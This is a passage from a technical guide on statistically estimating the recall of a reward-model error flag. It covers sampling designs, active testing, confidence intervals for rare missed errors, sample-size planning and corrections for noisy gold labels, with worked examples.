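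The linear path is the mixture described above. The geometric path multiplies the active probability raised to the power 1 − ρ by the uniform probability raised to the power ρ, then rescales the results to fit the budget. At ρ = 0.5, an item with an active probability of 0.0005 and a uniform probability of 0.01 gets 0.00525 on the linear path and 0.0022, before rescaling, on the geometric path. Li, Zrnic and Candès recommend the geometric path because it worked best of the three paths they compared on survey data.

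To choose ρ, they first estimate each item's squared prediction error, using past data or an initial batch of labels that counts toward the budget. They then search for the ρ that minimizes the average of estimated squared error divided by sampling probability. This fails when the active probabilities are proportional to the estimated errors, because the search then always returns ρ = 0 (pure active sampling), however wrong the estimates are.

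For each ρ, they find the worst-case variance, which is the highest variance across all sets of squared errors within a chosen distance of the estimated ones. They then pick the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance. Choosing a larger distance means trusting the estimates less, and it moves the design toward uniform sampling. They set the distance by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out parts of the data.

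They describe the result as never worse than uniform sampling. The theorem behind this claim shows that, in the limit of large samples, the variance is no higher than at either end of the path, provided that the chosen ρ converges to the best one. This convergence happens if the estimated errors converge to the true ones, the best ρ is unique, and all probabilities stay above a positive minimum. Only experiments support the claim for small samples and for estimates that remain wrong.

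Most of the experiments compare the methods by effective sample size, the number of labels that uniform sampling would need for the same precision. All methods could use a model's predictions to adjust the estimate.

- In a Pew survey after the 2020 US presidential election, the target was the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. When the sampling rule relied on an error estimate from little data, active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling. With more data it became more precise. Robust sampling was at least as good as both throughout.
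- In 2019 census data from California, the target was the relationship between age and income. Robust sampling beat both alternatives for every size of the initial batch.
- In three text-labeling tasks, on political bias, politeness and misinformation, the sampling rule used GPT-4o's stated confidence. The model was often overconfident, which led to very small probabilities and wide intervals. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative.
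- In a synthetic test with 1,400 labels, the error estimate was too low in one region and too high elsewhere. Active sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213 and robust sampling one of 1,491.

Li, Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the set of errors it guards against, and a poor choice can put the design too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. This choice is harder when measuring flag recall, because an initial batch of 200 random unflagged items from the worked population would contain about 6 errors, too few to learn where confident errors occur. With so little information, an operator has little reason to move far from uniform sampling within the unflagged items.

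### Active testing

The methods above can decide independently whether to sample each item. Active testing instead selects items one at a time and can update the sampling probabilities after each label. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate, a second model that predicts the labels, to find items on which the tested model probably has a high loss. An item leaves the pool once it has a label, so one divided by its probability in a single draw is no longer the correct weight.

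They correct for this with LURE, the "levelled unbiased risk estimator", which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) introduced in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. For N items and M labels, the weight of the item in draw number m is:

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × probability) − 1)

Before draw m, the pool contains N − m + 1 items. If all of them are equally likely to be drawn, the inner bracket is zero and the weight is 1. The less likely an item is to be drawn, the higher its weight. The factor (N − M) / (N − m) shrinks the correction when the labels cover much of the pool, and when M = N every weight is 1. An earlier version of the estimator gave items different expected weights depending on when they entered the sample. LURE removes that dependence, which generally lowers the variance.

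A labeled item with a weight of 1 stands for N / M items, which is 100 items in the worked population with 1,000 labels. If the first draw selects an item whose sampling probability was one twentieth of the uniform probability, that item has a weight of 19.8 and stands for about 1,980 items. LURE corrects for sequential selection, but it does not protect against badly chosen probabilities. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Active Surrogate Estimators* that poorly calibrated weights from early draws stay in the estimate even after the surrogate improves.

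To estimate recall, the operator divides the total LURE weight of flagged errors by the total LURE weight of all errors. The standard rule for selecting items is designed to estimate average loss, so it omits the factor |flag − recall| that a rule for estimating recall would include.

The results for language models are mixed. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) estimated the average loss of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on text classification. They built the surrogate by showing a model a few labeled examples in its prompt, then left it unchanged. In the main tests, with up to 400 labels, LURE's error was a median of 32% lower than uniform sampling's. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked even for a model ten times its size.

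The method failed in one setting, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate helped test a model of the same size on movie-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 45 items with the highest losses, 75% were mislabeled, and filtering out high-loss items solved the problem. The surrogate probably agreed with the tested model on these items and gave them low sampling probabilities, so a wrong label produced a large loss with a large weight.

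Liu and colleagues found that LURE was no longer more accurate than uniform sampling when the tested models wrote out full answers. They tried it on four benchmarks, using Qwen and GPT-5.4 surrogates' uncertainty about either the next token or the meaning of the answer. They attribute the failure to LURE's weights, which magnify every case in which the surrogate is confident and the tested model is wrong. Their stratified estimate, described in the previous section, avoids such weights and was more accurate than uniform sampling.

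The errors that matter for recall are confident ones, which other models often share, and LURE failed under that condition. Strata or a large share of uniform sampling are therefore safer for measuring recall, even though a pairwise reward judgment has only two possible verdicts and so resembles the classification tasks on which LURE worked. The exception is when a pilot shows that the surrogate can find confident errors.

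Berrada and colleagues also provide a check for operators who can run the procedure only once. They repeatedly resample the weighted losses and measure how much the estimate varies. Nominal 95% intervals for the size of the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time. If a sample contains no very confident errors, resampling it can't reveal that they are missing.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) combines LURE with a predictor of each item's loss. The method takes the difference between an item's predicted loss and the average predicted loss over the pool, multiplies it by λ, and subtracts the result from the item's true loss. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE. The benefit depends on the correlation between the LURE estimates from true and predicted losses. If the two estimates have similar variances,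 λ = 1 lowers the variance of the combined estimate when the correlation is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 does so when it is above 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5, the best λ lowers the variance by 25%. The paper's tests covered tabular data and images, so the gain for language models is unknown.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* proposes letting the surrogate fill in all the missing labels. Errors in the surrogate then directly affect the estimate, and Berrada and colleagues found this approach less reliable with their fixed surrogates. It would be especially dangerous for estimating recall, because a surrogate that shares the ensemble's mistakes would label missed errors as correct judgments.

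### Reusing an old targeted gold set

Many developers already have a gold set selected for another purpose. Its value for measuring recall depends on what they know about how its items were selected.

If the selection was random and the system logged the probabilities, the same labeled set can be used to estimate recall for new flags. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues show that a weighted sample collected for one classifier gives unbiased error estimates for others, including classifiers of a different type. The same argument applies to the two counts in the recall formula, as long as the developers did not use the labels to build or tune the new flag and the population is the one the old sample came from. The recall estimate may be imprecise if the new flag misses errors that had low sampling probabilities under the old design.

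When nobody logged the sampling probabilities, developers can sometimes model them from recorded facts such as the uncertainty score, the task and the date. This assumes, much as Begg and Greenes's correction does, that nothing else linked to the errors influenced which items were selected.

User complaints pose a related problem, because an item without a complaint may still be wrong. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (Schultheis and Babbar, 2021) studies a similar case, in which annotators choose from thousands of tags and overlook some that apply. The usual correction weights each recorded tag by one divided by its probability of being recorded. Researchers estimate that probability from the tag's frequency, using a formula whose two constants are available for only a few benchmark datasets.

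Small mistakes in such a model can distort the recall estimate. In the worked population, suppose complaints expose 540 of the 2,700 missed errors, or 20%. If the operator assumes a rate of 30%, the weighted count is 1,800 missed errors and estimated recall is 62.5%, while assuming 10% gives 5,400 missed errors and a recall of 35.7%. Even correct probabilities may not make the estimate usable. When Schultheis and Babbar removed too many tags, their unbiased recall estimate had too much variance to be usable.

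Weighting can't recover errors in items that had no chance of selection. This problem always arises when developers labeled only the 1,000 most uncertain items, since those items had a selection probability of 1 and all others had a probability of 0. To fix this, the operator can treat the excluded items as a separate stratum and draw a new random sample from it. Suppose the old design covered everything except the 40,000 very confident items. Its weighted recall estimate would be about 63.8%, which is too high because it leaves out 1,000 missed errors. A random sample of 400 excluded items would contain about 10 errors, each representing 100, and would correct the estimate to about 52.6%. Without new labels, the operator can only give a range for recall.

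Even a gold set with an unknown selection rule can help to train an error predictor or define strata for a new sample.

### One sample for every threshold

If the system stored each item's uncertainty score, a single weighted sample can be used to estimate recall at any threshold. The estimate is the total weight of the sampled errors whose scores pass the threshold, divided by the total weight of all sampled errors.

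Suppose an operator ranks the worked population from most to least uncertain and labels 900 items, with these results:

| Position in the ranking | Errors found | Weight of each | Estimated errors | Recall if review extends this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 45 | 40 | 1,800 | 31.6% |
| 5–10% | 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 52.6% |
| 10–20% | 9 | 100 | 900 | 68.4% |
| 20–50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 86.0% |
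| 50–100% | 4 | 200 | 800 | 100% |

Doubling the review budget from 10% to 20% of items would raise estimated recall from 52.6% to 68.4%, and the operator can learn this without collecting more labels. All the estimates share a denominator, so an unlucky draw among the most confident items shifts the whole curve. If the last row had 2 errors instead of 4, estimated recall at the 10% budget would be 56.6%. An operator who uses the curve to pick a threshold needs separate labels to measure recall at that threshold without bias from tuning.

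A set of sampling probabilities can be optimal for only one threshold, because the factor |flag − recall| changes with the threshold. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a study of evaluation when the items of interest are very rare, tests samples designed to estimate whole precision-recall curves. It reports that, with 5,000 labels on two datasets, updating the probabilities during sampling improved on fixed probabilities by less for these curves than for a single F-measure. Fixed probabilities work well when the tested model's scores approximate the true chance of each label, and updating helps most when they do not.

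## Confidence intervals and sample sizes when few missed errors are found

The precision of a recall estimate depends mainly on how many missed errors the sample contains. A sample of hundreds of labels can still give an imprecise estimate if it contains only two or three missed errors. The examples below assume that gold-quality review has already found all 3,000 flagged errors in the worked population, so only the unflagged sample contributes uncertainty.

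With 100 unflagged labels, each missed error in the sample stands for 900 in the population:

| Missed errors found | Chance of this result | Estimated missed errors | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 900 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 1,800 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 2,700 | 52.6% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 3,600 | 45.5% |
| 5 or more | 18.2% | 4,500 or more | 40% or less |

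If n missed errors are found, the standard error of the estimated total is roughly 1/√n of that total, which is 58% for 3 errors, 20% for 25 and 10% for 100. Finding 25 takes about 830 labels when 3% of unflagged items are wrong and about 8,300 when 0.3% are. Legal document search has the same problem, because the sample needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to how common the relevant documents are (*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, 2021).

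### Few false negatives in medical studies

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, examined this problem for medical tests. In their hypothetical screening program, 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have the disease. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have the disease. The naive sensitivity, which counts only biopsied patients, is 50 / 55 = 91%. Begg and Greenes's correction scales the counts up to all 500 patients, giving about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117 = 57%.

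The corrected figure depends heavily on those 5 patients, who are the false negatives:

| False negatives among 40 biopsies | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

The 95% interval for the disease rate among patients with normal scans runs from 4% to 27%, so chance alone could put the corrected sensitivity anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%.

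Cronin and Vickers then simulated a study of 5,000 subjects, 10% of whom had the disease. The test's AUROC was 0.75 when every subject had a gold-standard result. They then kept the gold-standard result for only about 10% of subjects, with the chance of keeping it rising from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test results to 34% in the highest. They drew five such samples from the same data, and the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. Each sample contained between 0 and 4 diseased subjects with test results below the median.

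Each of the simulation's 2,000 runs produced a 95% interval for the AUROC by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed data and measuring how much the estimate varies. At 10% verification, only 77% of these intervals contained the true value.

| Subjects verified | Chance of verification at low test results | Middle 95% of AUROC estimates | Intervals containing the true value |
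|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 30% | Low | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 60% | Moderate | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | Nearly the same as at high results | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost zero | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The last two rows distinguish the effect of the number of gold results from that of the number of false negatives. Verifying 10% of subjects, at nearly the same rate whatever their test result, worked better than verifying 60% but very few of those with low test results. These figures are for the AUROC, but sensitivity depends on the same scarce false negatives.

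The bootstrap has the same weakness as the resampling check for active testing. If the data include no false negatives, neither does any bootstrap sample, so every estimate of sensitivity is 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% among 435 women, 122 of whom had the definitive examination. A single false negative would have lowered that to 70%. By contrast, a heart scan study with 32 false negatives reported a sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40.

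### The rule of three

A sample with no missed errors still sets an upper limit on how many the population contains. If a share p of unflagged items is wrong, the chance that n random labels contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit on the residual error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 prompts.

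If none of the 100 labeled items in the worked example has an error, the upper limit on missed errors is 2.95% of 90,000 items, or about 2,660. Recall could therefore be as low as 3,000 / 5,660 = 53%, even though the point estimate is 100%.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, reported limits of this kind for AI judges. They planted a false claim in the source passages for each question, had three models answer from the altered passages, and had the same models judge the answers against the originals. A human reviewer then checked 88 verdicts. The reviewer found no missed errors in the 31 where the answer avoided the planted claim and the judge raised no objection, which gives an upper limit of about 10%. The reviewer also found no false alarms among 25 objections that had looked mistaken, which gives an upper limit of about 12%.

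A 10% limit on the residual error rate would guarantee only 25% recall in the worked population. The rule also requires a random sample of the group it describes. Selvam and Ghosh drew their cases from a queue capped at 12 per combination of answer type, answering model and judge, so their limits don't apply to all of the judges' verdicts. They describe the review as a check on why apparent errors arose, not an estimate of how common errors are.

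### Planning the sample size

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of error-free labels needed to support a given recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate the sample sizes in the first five rows below, and the last two follow from their formula. The recall column applies to the population in the worked example.

| Upper limit on residual error rate | Error-free labels needed | Recall supported |
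|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 25% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 2% | 149 | 62.5% |
| 1% | 299 | 76.9% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 87.0% |
| 0.37% | 808 | 90% |
| 0.18% | 1,707 | 95% |

Supporting 90% recall means showing that the flag missed at most 333 errors. If the sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives a required size of 3 / 0.0037 = 810 labels, close to the exact 808. The required size rises to about 1,280 labels with one error, 1,700 with two and 2,090 with three.

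These are the smallest samples that could support the claim, and even a flag that exceeds the target recall will often fail the test with them. If true recall were 95%, a sample of 808 unflagged items would have only a 24% chance of containing no errors. At that same true recall, the operator would need roughly 4,600 labels to have about an 80% chance of supporting 90% recall, and could accept up to 10 errors. An operator who expects recall to be only slightly above the target would need an even larger sample or a lower target.

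Without assumptions about where the errors are, choosing items more cleverly can reduce the labeling in the worked population by at most a factor of about 3.3 when the flag has missed nothing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of unflagged items that an audit must label if it wrongly certifies an inadequate flag at most 5% of the time and passes a flag with no missed errors at least 95% of the time. To support 90% recall in this population, the audit must label at least 240 unflagged items on average when the flag has missed nothing, while a plain random sample needs about 800. The minimum holds even if the audit uses earlier labels to choose each item and also labels every flagged item.

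### Three intervals for the same labels

When the sample does contain missed errors, the operator can calculate an interval in several ways.

The normal-approximation interval is the estimated recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the estimate varies symmetrically around the true recall.

The exact method first finds a Clopper-Pearson interval for the residual error rate. The upper end is the highest rate at which a sample would still contain the observed number of errors or fewer 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the lowest rate at which it would contain that number or more 2.5% of the time. The operator then converts each end into a number of missed errors, and that number into recall.

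Webber recommends a simulation that starts with a beta-binomial distribution for the number of errors in each stratum, with both parameters set to 0.5. For each stratum, it adds the number of errors in the sample to one parameter and the number of correct judgments to the other. It then draws a possible number of errors for each stratum and calculates recall, repeating this 40,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recall values.

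With the 3,000 flagged errors known, the three methods give these 95% intervals for recall:

| Missed errors found | Normal approximation | Exact interval | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 labels | 100% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 1 in 100 labels | 42% to 112% | 38% to 99% | 42% to 97% |
| 3 in 100 labels | 25% to 80% | 28% to 84% | 30% to 80% |
| 24 in 800 labels | 43% to 62% | 43% to 63% | 43% to 63% |

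The normal approximation fails in the first two rows. Its interval has zero width when the sample contains no missed errors, and extends beyond 100% when there is one. Webber also found a normal interval that exceeded 100% in results from the 2009 TREC Legal Track. For a team with an estimated recall of 78%, it reached 107%, while the beta-binomial interval ran from 45% to 93%. Once the sample contains 24 missed errors, the choice of method hardly matters.

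Webber tested the methods on simulated document collections. A "neutral" scenario covered a wide range of conditions. A "legal" scenario imitated the TREC collections. It used at least 500,000 documents, of which 0.3% to 11.5% were relevant, so samples of unretrieved documents often contained few or no relevant ones.

| Method | Coverage, neutral scenario | Coverage, legal scenario | Average width, legal scenario |
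|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proportion of relevant documents found | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Normal approximation | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Normal, adding 1 to each count | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Normal, adding 2 to each count | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the true recall. In the legal scenario, intervals from the normal approximation missed the true recall 14% of the time. The method in the first row did worse because it ignores the different sampling rates of retrieved and unretrieved documents. Adding one or two to the counts, a standard correction for an ordinary proportion, either helped only partly or made coverage worse.

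The beta-binomial method's 95% coverage is an average across populations, so its coverage can be lower for a particular one. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every population, but its intervals are wider. It suits an operator who has to defend a claim about one system, while the beta-binomial method suits routine tracking of many systems.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives similar advice for language model evaluations in general. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples of independent items. The paper finds that normal and bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small evaluations, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones are much more reliable.

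### Related responses to one prompt

All three methods treat the labels as independent random draws. This is correct if the operator picks individual judgments at random from the full list of unflagged items. The formulas then hold even if errors cluster on certain prompts, because the sample still represents the population.

When an operator draws prompts and labels every response to each, the labels may not be independent. Suppose the operator labels 10 responses to each of 10 prompts and finds no errors. If the reward model tends to get either all or none of a prompt's responses wrong, these 100 labels are worth only about 10 independent ones. The upper limit on the residual error rate is then 26% instead of 3%, and recall could be as low as 11% instead of 53%.

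Real cases usually lie between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the clustered standard error:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1 / n²) × sum over pairs in the same cluster of (score − mean) × (other score − mean)

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the 100 labels contain 3 errors, all on the same prompt, the ordinary standard error of the residual error rate is 1.7 percentage points and the clustered one is 2.9. When Miller compared the two on real evaluations of Anthropic models, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each math problem into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors for evaluations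 stored as one row per item.

A clustered standard error is still zero when the sample contains no errors, and it is unreliable with only a few clusters. When no errors are found, a cautious operator can use the number of prompts, instead of the number of responses, as the sample size in the rule of three. Spreading the labels over many prompts from the start is better where possible.

To predict recall on future prompts, an operator also has to treat the prompts as a sample. This makes little difference if the 100 labels come from nearly 100 different prompts.

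### Heavy importance weights

Unequal sampling probabilities reduce precision in a similar way. This loss can be summarized by the effective number of missed errors, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the previous section's example of uncertainty-based sampling, a typical sample could contain 17 missed errors with a weight of 100 and one with a weight of 2,000. The effective number is 3,700² / (17 × 100² + 2,000²) = 3.3, so the estimate from these 18 missed errors is about as uncertain as one from 3 errors with equal weights.

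The effective number doesn't help when a sample happens to contain none of the heavily weighted errors, because the weights in the sample don't show that those errors are missing. A safer method groups items with the same sampling probability into a stratum and sets an upper limit for each stratum. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the sum of these limits is valid if the limits' error probabilities add up to the permitted total.

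Suppose reviewers label 500 of the 50,000 ordinary unflagged items and find 17 errors, and label 20 of the 40,000 very confident ones and find none. These counts give the previous section's recall estimate of about 64%. If each stratum's upper bound has a 2.5% chance of being too low, there are at most 2,690 missed errors among the ordinary items and 6,740 among the very confident ones, so recall is at least 24%. More than two thirds of the possible missed errors are in the stratum with only 20 labels. If the 520 labels were instead drawn uniformly from all 90,000 items, they would contain about 16 errors and give a lower bound on recall of 42%.

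### Repeated looks at the data

A 95% limit allows a 5% chance of error for one test. Operators who test repeatedly until they get a good result have a higher chance of error.

In legal document search, reviewers often work until a rule of thumb suggests they have found most relevant documents, then sample the remaining documents. If the sample fails the test, they add it to the training data, continue the review and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that this process is more likely to stop when chance makes the result look too good. The same problem arises if reviewers repeat a test that passes whenever a sample contains no relevant documents. In *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues describe this bias when developers keep training a classifier and stop the first time its estimated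 effectiveness reaches a target.

Suppose a flag's true recall is just under 90%. A fresh sample of 808 unflagged items has a 5% chance of containing no errors, which would wrongly support a claim of 90% recall. If the operator makes ten unsuccessful attempts to improve the flag and tests each version on a new sample of this size, the chance of at least one false pass is 40%.

Extending a sample after it fails has a similar effect. An operator might find one error in 808 labels, which is too many to pass, and continue to 1,279, where one error in total is acceptable. Either sample size is valid if fixed in advance, but extending to the second only after failing the first raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to 7.6%.

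Operators can plan for several looks at the data by dividing the 5% error probability among them. With five looks at 1% each, an error-free sample needs about 1,240 labels instead of 808 to support 90% recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also point to confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the operator stops, as long as the operator chooses this method before seeing any labels.

Comparing several thresholds also raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. To set joint limits for ten thresholds, the operator can allow each limit a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Setting an upper limit of 1% on the residual error rate then takes 528 error-free labels per threshold instead of 299.

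Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a less demanding method for an operator who fixes the thresholds and the largest acceptable number of missed errors in advance. The operator first tests the threshold that flags the most items, at the full 5% error level. After each pass, the operator tests the threshold that flags the next most, then stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. Flagging fewer items can never reduce the number of missed errors, so the operator can choose an inadequate threshold only if the first inadequate one tested passes by mistake, which has at most a 5% chance. The method supports only the claim that the chosen threshold meets the original limit, and gives no separate figures for the other thresholds.

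### Reporting a lower bound

For most decisions, the risk is that recall is lower than it seems, so a one-sided 95% lower bound is the most useful figure. It is slightly higher than the lower end of a two-sided exact 95% interval because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on the low side instead of splitting it between both sides.

| Unflagged labels | Missed errors found | Estimated recall | 95% lower bound |
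|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 19% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 53% |
| 100 | 3 | 52.6% | 31% |
| 800 | 24 | 52.6% | 44% |
| 808 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

A lower bound also removes the incentive to label few unflagged items, because 20 labels can't support a bound above 19%.

If the number of flagged errors is also an estimate, the operator needs a lower limit for it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Of 500 selected sentences that are labeled, 100 are relevant, and of 300 unselected sentences that are labeled, none are. Allowing each sample a 2.5% chance of error, the filter selected at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so recall is at least 85.3%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would lower the bound to 79.4%, and two would lower it to 74.9%. Giving the unflagged sample a larger share of the total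 chance of error can raise the bound when that sample contributes most of the uncertainty, but the operator has to choose the split before seeing the labels.

Before labeling begins, the operator should write down the flag version, the population, the sample sizes, the confidence level and any planned interim looks at the results. The bound assumes the gold labels are correct.

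## When the gold labels are wrong

Measured recall looks too low if the people assigning gold labels mark correct judgments as errors, and too high if they miss the same confident errors as the reward system. Labeling more items fixes neither problem, because it only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong value.

### Random false alarms

Suppose raters recognize every reward error in the worked population but also call 2% of the correct judgments errors:

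| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| True errors | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| False alarms | 140 | 1,746 |
| Apparent errors | 3,140 | 4,446 |
| Apparent error rate | 31.4% | 4.94% |

Measured recall is 3,140 / 7,586 = 41.4%, but true recall is 52.6%. Most false alarms fall on unflagged items because most correct judgments are unflagged. The bias grows as missed errors become rarer. With a residual error rate of 0.3%, true recall would be 91.7% but measured recall would be 60.3%.

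When raters compare two responses, mistakenly picking the worse one creates a false alarm if the reward was right and hides an error if the reward was wrong. If raters make this mistake in 2% of all pairs, measured recall is 41.2%. False alarms outnumber hidden errors because the reward is right far more often than it is wrong.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang et al., 2015) calculates a similar effect for a hypothetical new typhoid test. The new test detects 80% of infections, and 20% of the patients are infected. The reference test misses 15% of infections and gives a false positive for 15% of uninfected people. Even if the two tests err independently, the new test seems to detect only 51% of infections, because 41% of the reference test's positive results are false.

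### Correcting for known label accuracy

Label sensitivity is the share of true errors that raters call errors, and label specificity is the share of correct judgments that they call correct. Together they determine the measured error rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

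true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describe this correction for labels that come from AI judges. In the worked example, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.98, so the corrected rate for unflagged items is (0.0494 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 3%. The same formula corrects the rate for flagged items from 31.4% to 30%, and recall returns to 52.6%.

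The result depends heavily on the assumed specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected residual error rate | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.0% | 61.9% |
| 98% (true value) | 3.0% | 52.6% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 46.2% |
| 100% | 4.9% | 41.4% |

At a true rate of 3%, a small mistake in specificity shifts the corrected rate about 32 times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity. The corrected rate is negative if the operator assumes more false alarms than there are apparent errors.

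Operators usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of items with more reliable labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To make the final interval reflect the uncertainty in these figures, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and a new sample of papers.

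A calibration set of that size would be too small for the population in the worked example. Three false alarms in 94 is a rate of 3.2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%, which is too wide when the residual error rate is only 3%. Estimating a false alarm rate of 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 780 correct judgments.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using the correction indiscriminately. The corrected estimate's variance is proportional to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², so the estimate becomes unstable when the labels are only slightly better than chance. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, the standard error is about twice as large as with nearly perfect labels.

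Operators can also reduce false alarms by carefully rechecking the items that the first raters marked as errors. In a sample of 800 unflagged items, these would be about 24 true errors and 16 false alarms, so rechecking about 40 items could remove most of the false alarms. The recheck can't find errors that the first raters overlooked.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose raters raise no false alarms and recognize every flagged error, but overlook half of the confident errors that the flag missed. They then find 3,000 flagged errors and 1,350 missed ones, and measured recall is 3,000 / 4,350 = 69.0%. With no false alarms, the general rule is:

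measured odds of recall = true odds of recall × (label sensitivity on flagged errors / label sensitivity on missed errors)

This formula has the same form as the one for unequal sampling rates. If raters overlook 20% of the errors in both groups, the two sensitivities cancel and measured recall stays at 52.6%. If they overlook half of the unflagged errors and none of the flagged ones, the measured odds that an error was flagged double.

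The standard correction helps only if the operator uses a separate sensitivity for each group. Overall, the raters find 4,350 of 5,700 errors, a sensitivity of 76.3%. Dividing each group's count by 0.763 gives 3,931 flagged errors and 1,769 missed ones. This corrects the total to 5,700 but leaves recall at 69.0%.

Storey and colleagues show how large this bias can be by comparing their hypothetical typhoid test with a blood culture that finds only half of all infections but never gives a false positive. Among 1,000 patients, 200 are infected. The culture finds 100 of them and the new test finds 160, so the new test's true sensitivity is 80%. If the two tests miss infections independently, the new test detects 80 of the 100 infections that the culture found, and its apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test detects only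 64 of the 100 infections that the culture missed but 96 of the 100 that it found, which raises the new test's apparent sensitivity to 96%.

A plausible recall figure is no evidence that the labels are good, because raters' false alarms and overlooked errors can offset each other. If raters call 2% of correct judgments errors and overlook half of the errors that review misses, measured recall is 50.4%, which is close to the true value only by accident. In the typhoid example, the reference test with 15% false positives gives the new test an apparent sensitivity of 78.6% when the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.7.

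### How reliable current labels are

In Li and colleagues' comparison of JEV and GPT-6, many of the judges' apparent errors on HaluEval, which tests whether answers are supported by evidence, came from wrong benchmark labels. Within a 990-item subset, one team member checked every item on which at least one judge had contradicted the benchmark, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Both judges had contradicted the benchmark on 26 of the checked HaluEval items, and the evidence did not support the benchmark's label on 24 of those. After correction, JEV's apparent errors on 240 HaluEval answers fell from 30 to 10, and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. On JudgeBench, however, the checker sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 items where the judges disagreed, so most of JEV's apparent errors there were real.

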